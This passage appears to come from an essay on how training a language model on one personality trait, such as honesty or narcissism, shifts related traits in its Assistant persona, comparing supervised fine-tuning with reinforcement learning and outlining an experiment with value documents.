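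Associations should also work in both directions. Suppose that of 100 characters, 40 are honest and fair, 10 are honest but unfair, 20 are fair but dishonest, and 30 are neither. The odds that a character is fair are 4 to 1 among the honest and 2 to 3 among the dishonest, so honesty multiplies the odds of fairness by 6. The odds that a character is honest are 2 to 1 among the fair and 1 to 3 among the unfair, so fairness also multiplies the odds of honesty by 6. The two multipliers match for any four numbers. If a model treated its training as evidence about the Assistant, training on honesty should therefore increase fairness roughly as much as training on fairness increases honesty. The effects wouldn't be exactly equal, because the model doesn't start with an Assistant that has the opposite trait.

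This largely failed with supervised fine-tuning, where side effects in one direction correlated with those in the other at only 0.18. For example, training on honesty-humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly what correlations in people had suggested, but training on narcissism lowered honesty-humility by only 0.08. The idea fits reinforcement learning better, where the correlation was 0.56. Fifty written examples may teach a model a lot about style and subject matter unrelated to the trait, while a reward for the trait lets the model find its own way of showing it.

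Since the trained value usually changes most, a developer has some control over which value she strengthens. None of these studies trained on value documents, so the experiment in the last column of the table is still missing. To run it, she could write one set of documents about an honest Assistant and another of the same length that adds, with reasons and examples, that its honesty is tactful and doesn't extend to unasked criticism. She could use a third set on no particular topic to measure drift. If the second set reduced bluntness while honesty rose just as much, that would support the argument that the wording can separate the two traits. If both sets produced the same Assistant, she would have to rely on demonstrations to separate them.
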